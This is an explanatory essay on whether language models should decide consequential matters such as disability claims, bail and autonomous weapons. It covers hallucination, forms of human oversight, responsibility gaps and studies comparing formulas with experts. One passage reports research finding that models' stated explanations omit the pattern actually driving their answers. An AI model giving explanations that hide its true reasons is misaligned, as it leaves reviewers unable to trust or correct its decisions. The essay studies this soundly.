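# Should AI Replace Human Judgement in Consequential Decisions? Hallucination, Oversight and Accountability

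## What it means to let a language model decide

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Doctors, lawyers, police officers and civil servants use them to summarise records, draft documents and recommend what to do, and some organisations treat the output as the decision. The models also sometimes state falsehoods as fact, an error commonly called hallucination. Engineers, lawyers, philosophers and public officials disagree about whether a model should make decisions that change someone's life, and about who should be held accountable for its mistakes.

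### One claim, handled four ways

A hypothetical 54-year-old warehouse worker in the United States has a damaged spine, can no longer do her job, and claims disability benefits. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), the Social Security Administration receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year, and one person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, with much of the material repeated from earlier visits. A federal field office takes in her claim and passes it to a state agency, where an examiner decides whether she qualifies.

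A caseworker who handles the claim alone reads the file, weighs the evidence and writes the decision. This takes time, and the average wait for a first decision was 231 days in August 2024. Pending claims have since fallen from 1.27 million to 830,000 over twenty months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. People also decide differently. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance, the share of claims granted by judges who hear appeals has ranged from 10% to 90%. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a separate disability programme. Its staff mishandled an estimated 9,300 of the 27,100 cases in which they proposed or made cuts to a veteran's payments, about 34%, according to MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Inspector General*, a summary of an official review from August 2026.

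A model could instead process the 1,000 pages and draft a summary with a proposed decision, which the caseworker would check against the file before deciding. Some state examiners already use a tool called IMAGEN for part of this work. It sorts medical records and puts the key evidence first. The agency told the Academy's task force that it might in future also use generative AI to help write the decisions.

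A third way is for the model to produce the finding and the letter, and for a reviewer to approve them or send them back. On paper this is almost the same as working with a draft, but it differs in whether the person forms a view of the file or only of the output. Official assurances tend to leave that open. At a July 2026 congressional hearing covered in FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, a VA technology official testified that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That would be true whether the examiner read everything or just clicked "approve". At the same hearing, Congresswoman Nikki Budzinski argued that the loss of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 makes it harder to keep a person involved at all.

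Finally, the model can decide alone, with a person looking at the case only if the claimant appeals. The VA has come close to this with an older kind of software, a program that extracts data from scanned documents and applies fixed rules to survivors' claims for death benefits. The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed an estimated 8,100 of the program's decisions. It found that the evidence supported granting the benefit in most of them, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural deficiency, such as leaving out a finding in the claimant's favour. At least 2% contained legal errors, which resulted in about $2.7 million in improper payments. That 2% isn't comparable to the 34% for human staff, because the two reviews looked at different kinds of decision and counted different things as errors. Language models also fail less predictably than a rules-based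 program, in which a faulty rule produces the same fault every time.

### How a model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually at random but weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, which determine the probabilities, until it assigns high probability to text that people wrote. Further training makes the kinds of answer that people rate well more likely.

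Suppose the draft on the warehouse worker so far reads "On 14 March the treating physician found that the claimant could lift". If the file contains a lifting test with a result of 10 pounds, and that page is in the model's input, most of the probability should fall on "10". If nobody ever tested her, the model still calculates a probability for every token, and the figures that usually appear in such letters get the highest probabilities. The software then picks one. The finished sentence has a date, a doctor and a number, and looks the same as a sentence based on a real test.

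No step in this procedure checks a finished sentence against the world. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, trace chatbots' factual mistakes to this reliance on probable patterns. Training adds to the problem where it rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. The style of an answer does little to help readers spot these mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite earlier studies showing that users take fluent prose, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

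Developers can add checks around the model. The Social Security Administration has an internal chatbot that retrieves passages from policy documents and links each answer to its source, and MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* describes frontline staff using it daily. The link lets readers check the answer but doesn't change how the model writes it. Because the software draws tokens by chance, the same file can also yield different answers on different days, which is a problem in a benefits office.

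### What counts as a hallucination

In the narrow sense, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. An invented court case is the standard example, and the lifting test that never happened is another. If the draft contains the sentence "she stopped driving last year" and the file has nothing about driving, the sentence is a hallucination even if she did stop. Researchers call this unfaithfulness. Scott Logic (2024), a software consultancy, gives the example of a meeting summary that includes events missing from the transcript.

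Other errors in the same draft would have different causes. A clerk may have put another patient's report in the file, and the model may have summarised it correctly. Something similar happened in 2024, when Google's AI summary described a sequel to the film *Encanto* that does not exist. The details came from a website where fans post invented films. The programmer Simon Willison first called this a hallucination, but after readers objected he agreed that it was not a classic one, because the model had summarised what the search system gave it. He still considered it a fault in Google's product as a whole. That seems right, but the fix is to improve how the product chooses its sources.

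An error of reasoning is a false conclusion drawn from true statements. The draft accurately repeats the file's finding that the claimant can lift 10 pounds, then concludes that she can go back to loading pallets. An omission is harder to see. The draft leaves out the surgeon's opinion on page 640, which would have settled the case in her favour. Willison noted of research tools in general that a reader who follows up the references can catch most inventions, but no reference leads to what the tool left out. Checking the cited page would not expose the misfiled report either, because the page is there and matches the draft. Only someone who reads the whole file and notices the wrong patient's name on the report will find both the omission and the misfiling.

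In everyday use, "hallucination" now covers all of this. Mike Caulfield, who devised a widely taught method for checking online sources, complained in September 2025 that the word "has become nearly worthless" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*). He said it first referred to a strange and mostly non-human behaviour, in which models made things up entirely, and that people then stretched it to any error or imperfect summary. Even specialists use it loosely. The definition that Mitchell and colleagues give, inaccurate or fabricated content presented as though factual, would include the misfiled report. A figure for "hallucinations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors the researchers counted.

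Others object to the metaphor itself. An article from United Nations University argues that it excuses developers by making a product's failure look like a quirk of the machine.

### Consequential decisions, and where the person stands

A consequential decision materially affects someone's health, liberty, money, work or legal rights, as refusing the warehouse worker her income does. Legislators have begun to write the term into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) applies it to decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for or compensation related to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. That list covers the disability claim but is narrower than the ordinary meaning because it omits arrest and bail. The act also covers tools that only "materially influence" a decision, so a human signature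 does not by itself exempt a system. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe the three usual positions a person can have relative to an automated system and how each tends to fail.

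| Form of oversight | What the person does | On the disability claim | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision | A reviewer signs every letter before it goes out | Approval becomes a rubber stamp when volume is high |
| On the loop | Watches, and can intervene | A supervisor monitors the day's decisions and stops odd ones | Attention fades; frequent alerts wear it down |
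| Over the loop | Sets the rules and reviews totals | The agency fixes the criteria and audits results each quarter | Harm to an individual comes to light late, if at all |

In-the-loop review weakens when a person has too many proposals to check. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose reviewer checks about 300 of a system's proposals in a day. Over eight hours, that leaves 96 seconds for each, too little time to open a 1,000-page file and find page 640. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, weakens the review further.

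"Human in the loop" is also vaguer than it looks in the table. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how companies use the phrase, calls one typical definition, human input "at some level", practically meaningless. That definition would fit both the caseworker who reads everything and borrows a paragraph from the model and the reviewer with 96 seconds.

Organisations can combine these forms of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hospital in which a radiologist overrides a single wrong reading, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many readings, and a committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients. However, practice may be moving away from case-by-case approval. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants said that having a person in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to having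 a person on the loop as confidence in the systems grows.

### Who caused it, who is to blame, who explains, who pays

Suppose a reviewer approved the letter refusing the warehouse worker's claim, and the refusal was based on the invented lifting test. People will ask who is responsible, but "responsible" can mean at least four things.

The model produced the false sentence, so the cause lies with its developer's product, but the blame may belong elsewhere. If an office manager set a quota of three hundred files a day after staff had warned him that nobody could check them at that speed, most people would blame him before they blamed the developer, which had stated in its documentation that the model invents medical details. The examiner whose name is on the letter has to explain the refusal to the claimant, though he had no say in the quota or the choice of model. If she wins her appeal,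 the Social Security Administration pays the benefits she should have had.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. Liability is the narrower, legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty for harm. Someone can have either duty without deserving blame. An employer, for example, often has to pay for an employee's honest mistake. This matters when there is a responsibility gap, the term philosophers use for a harm caused by an automated system for which no person can fairly be blamed. If there had been no reckless quota, and the reviewer had been careful and the developer candid, there might be nobody to blame for the invented test. The deployer, the organisation that put the model to use, could still owe the claimant an explanation and her money.

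Darapaneni and colleagues instead divide a decision into stages. A prediction (she can do light work) must be accurate, and a recommendation (refuse) must rest on proper grounds. Whoever makes the decision must have exercised judgement, with real power to override the recommendation. Whoever carries it out needs the authority to do so and, ideally, a way to undo it. They present this as their own synthesis rather than settled law. It is useful mainly because it shows how little the reviewer is responsible for. She answers for the quality of her approval, but someone else chose the model, wrote its instructions and connected it to the system that sends the letters.

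### Three positions

Some believe that a person must make every consequential decision and that a model may at most advise. They argue that the claimant is entitled to the judgement of someone who can understand her situation and answer to her for the result.

Others would let the system decide wherever it makes fewer errors than the people it replaces, and have it pass doubtful cases to a person. They think the claimant most needs a correct decision, and that human approval is worth having only if it makes a correct decision more likely.

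A third group would place the duty to test, monitor, explain and compensate on the organisations that build and deploy the model. It thinks the argument about signatures is misdirected, because a reviewer at the end of a queue controls very little.

Part of this disagreement is about values, and no measurement will settle whether a claimant has a right to a human decision even when the human errs more. But much of it is about facts. It depends on how often models hallucinate on this kind of work and whether they can identify doubtful cases, since a plan to hand those cases to people fails if they can't. The value of requiring a reviewer's signature depends on how many false statements reviewers catch and how many correct ones they make wrong. Errors that nobody caught help show how much damage an unchecked model does. And those who would fine, sue or discipline a reviewer or company after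 an error need evidence that the threat of these penalties makes the next error less likely.

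## The case that a person must decide

Some people would object to a model deciding disability claims even if it never made a mistake, while others object because of the particular way models fail. Both groups conclude that a person must make every consequential decision. They argue that nobody can hold a machine to account, that its errors may leave nobody to blame, that a claimant deserves a hearing from someone who can understand her, and that a single model, unlike a thousand caseworkers, repeats the same mistake wherever organisations use it.

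### A machine cannot answer for what it does

If an examiner carelessly refuses the warehouse worker's claim, she can demand his reasons, his manager can discipline him, and he may feel ashamed when he learns she lost her home. None of this works on a language model. It has no salary or reputation to protect, and when somebody asks why it refused her claim, it produces more text the same way it produced the refusal.

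The best-known version of this argument is a single page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course, which says "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a tweet of February 2017, whose author said the page came from internal training. It had reportedly turned up among the work papers of somebody's father, and a flood in 2019 destroyed the original. An IBM archivist searched several times and found nothing, but this proves little because branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. The only evidence for the date and source is therefore one photograph and the word of the person who posted it. The page may well be genuine, but this evidence does not justify citing it as IBM's policy.

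Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already made a fuller case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and he was troubled by how readily people confided in it. His book distinguishes deciding, a calculation that a programmer who knows the rules can automate, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living a human life. On the disability claim, a program can decide whether a lifting result of 10 pounds falls below a threshold, but a person has to choose whether it is right to hold this woman to that threshold. Weizenbaum concluded that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they are able to.

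Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, a reply to the IBM page, thinks the slogan is backwards. He argues that people who use it mean that nobody can punish a computer socially, and that social punishment is only a clumsy way of getting better behaviour. Engineers can monitor a machine constantly and reprogram it at the first sign of trouble, which would be a monstrous way to treat an employee. He has a good point about punishment. Even if wrongdoers deserve it whatever its effects, that is hardly a reason to prefer a system with more wrongdoers in it. His confidence about repair seems more justified for a faulty rule in a program than for a language model, because no engineer can open the model and delete its tendency to invent lifting tests.

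Reasons are harder to replace than punishment. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023) gave two early chatbots example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to pick A on the next question, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. People also often rationalise a decision after making it, as DeVita concedes in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, despite being sceptical of leaving such decisions to machines.

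An examiner's stated reasons are useful even when they are a poor record of his thinking, because he has committed himself to them. If he tells a judge that he discounted a surgeon's opinion because it was two years old, he will have to justify relying on a three-year-old opinion to refuse someone else. A model's explanation doesn't commit anyone in this way until an official adopts it.

### When nobody is to blame

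The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He was writing about machines that learn from data, and his argument has two premises:

1. A manufacturer or operator is fairly responsible for what a machine does only if he could predict and control it.
2. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can, even in principle, predict everything it will do.
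3. So for some of the harm that learning machines cause, no person is fairly responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, and treated the gap as something that society would have to face. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), on weapons that choose their own targets, ends in a prohibition:

1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
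2. When a weapon chooses its own target, neither the programmer nor the commanding officer controls the choice, so neither can fairly bear responsibility for it.
3. The weapon cannot bear it either, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
4. So it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

Both arguments assume that someone who could not foresee or control a particular act is not to blame for it. That assumption is doubtful for language models. Nobody could have predicted that a model would invent a lifting test on 14 March for this claimant, but it is common knowledge that models invent details. Similarly, a dog's owner may know that it bites without being able to predict whom it will bite. An agency that uses a model for medical findings has foreseen the kind of harm that may follow, and that is enough for us to blame people for negligence. That leaves cases in which everyone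 took care and the error still got through. These will occur, but they also occur in hospitals that use no AI.

Two philosophers have raised more general doubts about the responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that we can hold someone responsible by tracing an act to her character, asking her to justify it, or imposing a sanction. He thinks these practices are flexible enough to deal with harm from learning machines, even when one of them fails. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that those who worry about gaps have not made clear when one arises or explained why it would be bad. He examines the two explanations he considers most important, that gaps have harmful consequences and that they violate the rules of just war, and finds neither convincing.

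John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns decisions in which every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the only available organ. Whoever makes such a choice may be troubled by it for years. People already cope by pretending that the choice was easy or by passing it to a colleague, who then bears the burden. Danaher argues that handing the choice to a machine spares everyone that burden, but only if we are willing to hold nobody responsible for the outcome. His argument does not apply to the warehouse worker's claim, which has a right answer that somebody can find by reading the file.

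Even if the gap is real, putting a person in the process closes it only when that person controls the result. An examiner who reads the file and decides badly is fairly to blame. A reviewer with 96 seconds per case has no real chance to prevent an error, so adding their signature provides only a name, and perhaps a scapegoat.

### What the claimant deserves

Blame and punishment concern the people who run the system. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) finds that research on human oversight similarly usually centres on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person being judged has room to understand the judgement, question it and change its terms.

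Suppose the warehouse worker can lift 10 pounds once, but then has to lie down for an hour. The form has no box for this. A caseworker who hears her describe it can see why it matters, even if no earlier claimant has told him anything similar. A model may treat her the same as any other claimant who can lift 10 pounds.

DeVita thinks people would do better here because a high-stakes decision combines facts with questions of what people owe one another, which people learn to answer by living among others. His example is an emergency room after a motorway pile-up, where doctors keep revising who to treat first as new facts and obligations appear. He considers this too complex to compute. He criticises a proposal by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg to survey people about which features of a case matter morally, remove the answers that reflect bias, and train a system on the rest.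 For kidney transplants, time on the waiting list would count but race would not.

DeVita's doubt is a prediction about what software can do, and a better system could prove it wrong. A better system could also undermine the argument about the unusual claimant, since a chatbot can ask her how often she can lift the weight too. If she deserves a human hearing only because people understand unusual cases better than software does, she will lose her claim to one once software understands them equally well.

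The philosopher Christine Susienka avoids this problem by assuming that the machine gets the answer right. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that leaving a life-altering decision to AI degrades the person it concerns, even when human experts would have decided the same way. Her argument relies on recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. To show this respect, someone has to endorse the judgement for this particular person, aware of what it will mean for her life, and tell her. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A doctor or judge who passes on a system's output without endorsing it has not borne that weight. She argues that a system cannot bear it either, because it has no self-awareness and does not share our vulnerability. She adds that the person is entitled to a judgement about herself, whereas a statistical prediction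 describes people who resemble her in certain respects.

Danaher takes the opposite view and counts it a benefit when nobody has to bear the burden of a terrible choice, while Susienka thinks nobody should be unmoved by such a choice. They may both be right about different decisions. A doctor choosing between two dying patients gains little by suffering over it, but an official who feels nothing when he cuts off someone's income is likely to stop examining cases closely.

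Much human decision-making already fails Susienka's standard. The examiner who decides the warehouse worker's case on paper may never meet her, and may know her only as one file among dozens. Susienka could reply that he is at least capable of seeing her as a person, and that she can complain if he doesn't. That reply supports giving examiners fewer files as much as it supports keeping models out.

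Her second argument is that officials who apply a rule to one person after another keep having to ask whether the rule is right. She fears that they and their fellow citizens will stop asking once a machine applies it. She also doubts that the power to override a system would help much, because people would usually give in to pressure to conform.

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, probably those touching liberty, health and close relationships, and she wants public debate to settle which. She names Aziz Huq among the advocates of such a right. In fact Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts it. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines four possible grounds for the right:

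- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- The person judged has an interest in taking part and in hearing reasons.
- The state might otherwise act without proper reasons or without treating people as individuals.
- Machine decisions might harm people other than the one judged.

Huq finds that none of these arguments supports a general right to a human decision. He proposes an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which he thinks would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination better.

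Susienka and Huq disagree over whether anything is missing when a tested system decides correctly, after the claimant has been heard and given an explanation. On Huq's approach, the claimant has little to complain about. Susienka thinks the essential thing is still missing, and no measurement could show her to be wrong. But she does not want to rule out that someone who has faced years of biased officials might prefer a machine, and this limits her argument. If claimants may choose the machine, they have a right to ask for a person. This is weaker than a rule that a person must decide every case, which would apply even to claimants who would rather have the machine.

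### The same mistake everywhere

Human examiners make different mistakes, so a second examiner can correct a refusal that the first got wrong. Suppose 1,000 people with a rare spinal condition all qualify for benefits, and each examiner wrongly refuses one in ten of them, independently of other examiners. After the first round, 100 people have been wrongly refused. If all of them appeal to a second examiner, about 10 are still wrongly refused. But if one model with the same 10% error rate handles both rounds, and the same wording in the medical records misleads it each time, all 100 are still wrongly refused. An audit of first decisions would miss this difference because it would find the same error rate for the model and the examiners.

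Real cases are less clear-cut, because examiners share training, guidance and prejudices, so their errors overlap, and a language model's answers vary from day to day. Still, a model that has learned to misread a certain kind of record will tend to repeat the error.

Results can also get worse when everybody uses one system. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed a mathematical model of firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. In the model, the firms together can end up with worse hires when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it ranks applicants more accurately than any single firm does. Firms that share an algorithm get the same ranking, whereas a second firm using its own imperfect judgement may spot a good applicant whom the first one missed.

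Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody, since the applicant can try elsewhere. They think she is wronged when the same algorithm rejects her everywhere, because an arbitrary quirk then shuts her out of a whole field of work. A disability claimant is worse off still, because there is only one agency to apply to.

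None of these authors shows that the decision-maker must be human. Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness to the algorithm's decisions. An agency could also send appeals to a model from another company, though this may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

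People might be a better source of independent judgement, but only if they form a view before they see the model's output. Five hundred reviewers who approve drafts from one model will repeat its mistakes about as consistently as the model would alone. Variety among people also has a drawback. The disability judges whose grant rates differed so widely did not share one blind spot, but their claimants' incomes depended on which judge they drew. A uniform error is at least easier to fix, because one correction fixes it everywhere if someone notices it.

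### In principle, or only for now

Weizenbaum and Susienka would keep their objections however good the software became, while others would drop theirs once it was reliable enough. The two groups are easy to confuse because both currently want a person to decide. Benjamin Kwan, a neuroradiologist who studies the use of language models in assessing trainee doctors, sounds like he belongs to the first group when he says in Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, "I don't think we should ever replace the human in these decisions". But to explain why a tool should not decide alone whether a trainee passes, he cites bias, which better tools might reduce.

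A dispute over weapons in 2026 showed the difference. In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, told the AI company Anthropic to lift all restrictions on military use of its model Claude and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

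In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends each restriction on different grounds. He calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. More accurate software would not answer that objection, and might make it stronger. He writes that weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He says that Anthropic offered to help improve their reliability and that the department did not accept. He also doubts that such weapons would show the judgement of trained troops without proper oversight and guardrails, which he says do not exist today. The statement gives no level of reliability at which Anthropic would change its mind.

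The department's response was mostly about who sets the terms. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the Associated Press reported. *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described putting scenarios to Anthropic one at a time, including a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and receiving an exception for each. He found this unworkable because he could not foresee every use over the next 20 years, according to SecurityWeek.

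Parnell's "human involvement" permits more autonomy than it seems to. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this does not require a human in the loop. A commander can assess the area and decide to launch a weapon that then finds and attacks targets by itself. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a January memo had "apparently removed" even this requirement, but in April the Congressional Research Service still described it as in force. It also noted that the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside such weapons.

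After talks failed, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the courts have split over the department's response. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that on 25 September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither decides whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

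On Sparrow's view, Amodei's position only delays the problem. If a future model passed the tests, Anthropic's stated objection would no longer apply, but there would still be nobody to hold responsible for a death when the weapon alone had selected the target.

### Must a person decide, or only answer?

Nobody can hold a computer accountable, but the IBM page's conclusion that a computer must not decide also depends on an unstated assumption, that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it. Institutions seldom work that way. A minister answers for refusals she never saw, and a hospital answers for the results of its laboratory machines. If the requirement is only that somebody must answer for every decision, the Social Security Administration could let a model refuse the claim, provided it named an official to answer for the refusal. That official would need a duty to explain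 the refusal and the power to reverse it, and she would have to bear the consequences if she had let a bad system run.

That official would have trouble explaining the decision. She can't rely on the model's account of its own reasons, which Turpin and colleagues found can be misleading. She could describe how the agency tested the system and how often it errs, but the warehouse worker wants to know why it refused her claim in particular. To tell her, the official would have to open the file, find the lifting test or discover that there isn't one, and form her own view, which amounts to deciding the case. A duty to answer therefore requires someone with the time, skill and authority to decide again whenever a claimant objects. That takes far fewer people than deciding every claim by hand, but far more than having someone sign off on the system's decisions.

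This could be enough for the warehouse worker if the second decision comes quickly and the agency pays what it owes her. But she has to object first, and people who are ill or who trust official letters often don't. It is not enough for decisions that nobody can undo. If a weapon selects the wrong house, the commander can explain the error and resign after the strike, but neither will help the people who were inside. In such cases, a person's judgement helps only if it comes before the act and prevents the mistake. The argument for a human decision then depends on whether people make fewer such mistakes than the machine.

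## The case for letting the system decide where it errs less

Supporters of letting a system decide point out that people also make mistakes, may judge the same file differently on different days, and may take months to get to it. They argue that if a tested system makes fewer or less harmful mistakes in some kind of decision, insisting on a person means accepting avoidable harm.

### Compared with whom

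The argument rests on a comparison of expected harm. On this view, a system should take over a given kind of decision when:

*system's error share × average harm per error < person's error share × average harm per error + harm from the longer wait for a person*

The error share is the proportion of all decisions that are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that examiners get 10 in every 100 disability claims wrong, that a system would get 7 wrong, and that the mistakes are equally serious. The system would then make three fewer wrong decisions per 100 claims, and its faster decisions would spare claimants like the warehouse worker months without an income. If the wait for an examiner is long enough, a system could pass this test even if it made slightly more mistakes than the examiners.

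This position applies to one kind of decision at a time, so someone can support letting a model renew prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets and still oppose letting it grant bail. Applying it also requires error rates for both the system and the staff who now decide, and many organisations do not know how often their own staff err.

Waiting matters most where there are too few people to do the work. In Utah, the number of primary care doctors per 10,000 residents fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024, while the number of specialists rose, according to preliminary figures from the state's Office of Professional Licensure Review. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. A patient whose tablets run out before she can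 get an appointment may have to go without them unless a machine can renew her prescription.

### Formulas against experts

Researchers were comparing experts with mechanical methods long before language models existed. University of Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared two ways of predicting such things as whether a parolee would reoffend, a student would pass a course or a psychiatric patient would recover. A clinician weighs the facts by judgement, while a formula adds them up using fixed weights derived from earlier cases with known outcomes. In all but one of the roughly twenty studies Meehl found, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

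*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with those made by a mechanical method, such as a statistical formula. The mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians clearly won in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, so the advantage was modest. Experience did not help the clinicians catch up, and they did relatively worse when the information included an interview. The interview result weakens the argument that a human hearing makes decisions more accurate, though a hearing may have other value.

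Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to mistake ordinary cases for exceptions like this one, and override the formula when they shouldn't.

The formula's advantage comes partly from treating the same facts the same way every time. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated how individual clinicians diagnosed patients from a personality test. On average, the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They followed each clinician's general approach without the inconsistency that fatigue can cause.

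Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation between judgements "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They describe a study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average prison term was 7 years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. The judges agreed unanimously to impose a prison term in only 3 of the 16 cases.

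Errors in opposite directions may look harmless because they average out. The book uses a standard formula to explain why they are not:

*mean squared error = bias² + noise²*

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the judgements around their own average. Suppose the warehouse worker can lift 10 pounds, and half the examiners put the figure at 5 and half at 15. The average is right, so the bias is zero, but every examiner is off by 5 pounds and the mean squared error is 0² + 5² = 25. If the threshold for benefits is 10 pounds, half the examiners will grant them and half will refuse, and a wrongful refusal in one office does not make up for a wrongful payment in another.

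### Bail, and the outcomes nobody saw

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared a program with judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required these judges to consider the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers took about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained the program on some of them to predict missed court dates from the defendant's charge, criminal record and age.

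A defendant in jail has no chance to miss court, so nobody knows what he would have done. The judge may also have jailed him for something that the data leave out, such as how he behaved in the courtroom. The researchers dealt with this in four steps:

1. They used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.
2. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, all of whom had a known outcome.
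3. They let the program "jail" the riskiest of these until its release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges.
4. They compared missed court dates among those still free with missed court dates among the defendants whom the stricter judges released.

In this comparison, the program only jailed additional defendants, so the researchers didn't have to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved. The program jailed the same share of people as the stricter judges did, with fewer missed court dates.

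The study's best-known figures depend on a further assumption, that defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released. The figures come from a simulation in which the program ranks everyone and releases the safest, including some people whom judges had jailed. The program could have cut failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then missed court.

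A judge may have aims besides getting defendants back to court, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally. The researchers checked several of these and found that the program could improve results on those too. Still, these findings come from a simulation on old records.

Benefit offices have the same gap in their records. If the agency refuses the warehouse worker's claim and she does not appeal, it never learns whether it was wrong. An error rate based only on appeals would leave out her case, whether an examiner or a model made the decision.

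### Why a language model needs its own test

These results only partly apply to language models. Researchers fit the weights in a bail formula to what earlier defendants did, and the formula cannot introduce a previous conviction that isn't in its inputs. A language model is trained mostly on text rather than on outcomes. It may hallucinate a fact it is supposed to weigh, and it is less consistent than the formula.

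The older studies therefore show that experts can be beaten and help explain why, but they provide little evidence about whether a particular model beats them. An agency could make better use of this evidence by dividing the work. A model would find the lifting test in the 1,000-page file, someone would check the figure against the page, and a fitted formula would combine it with the other facts. The research since Meehl would then apply to the formula, though not to the model's search.

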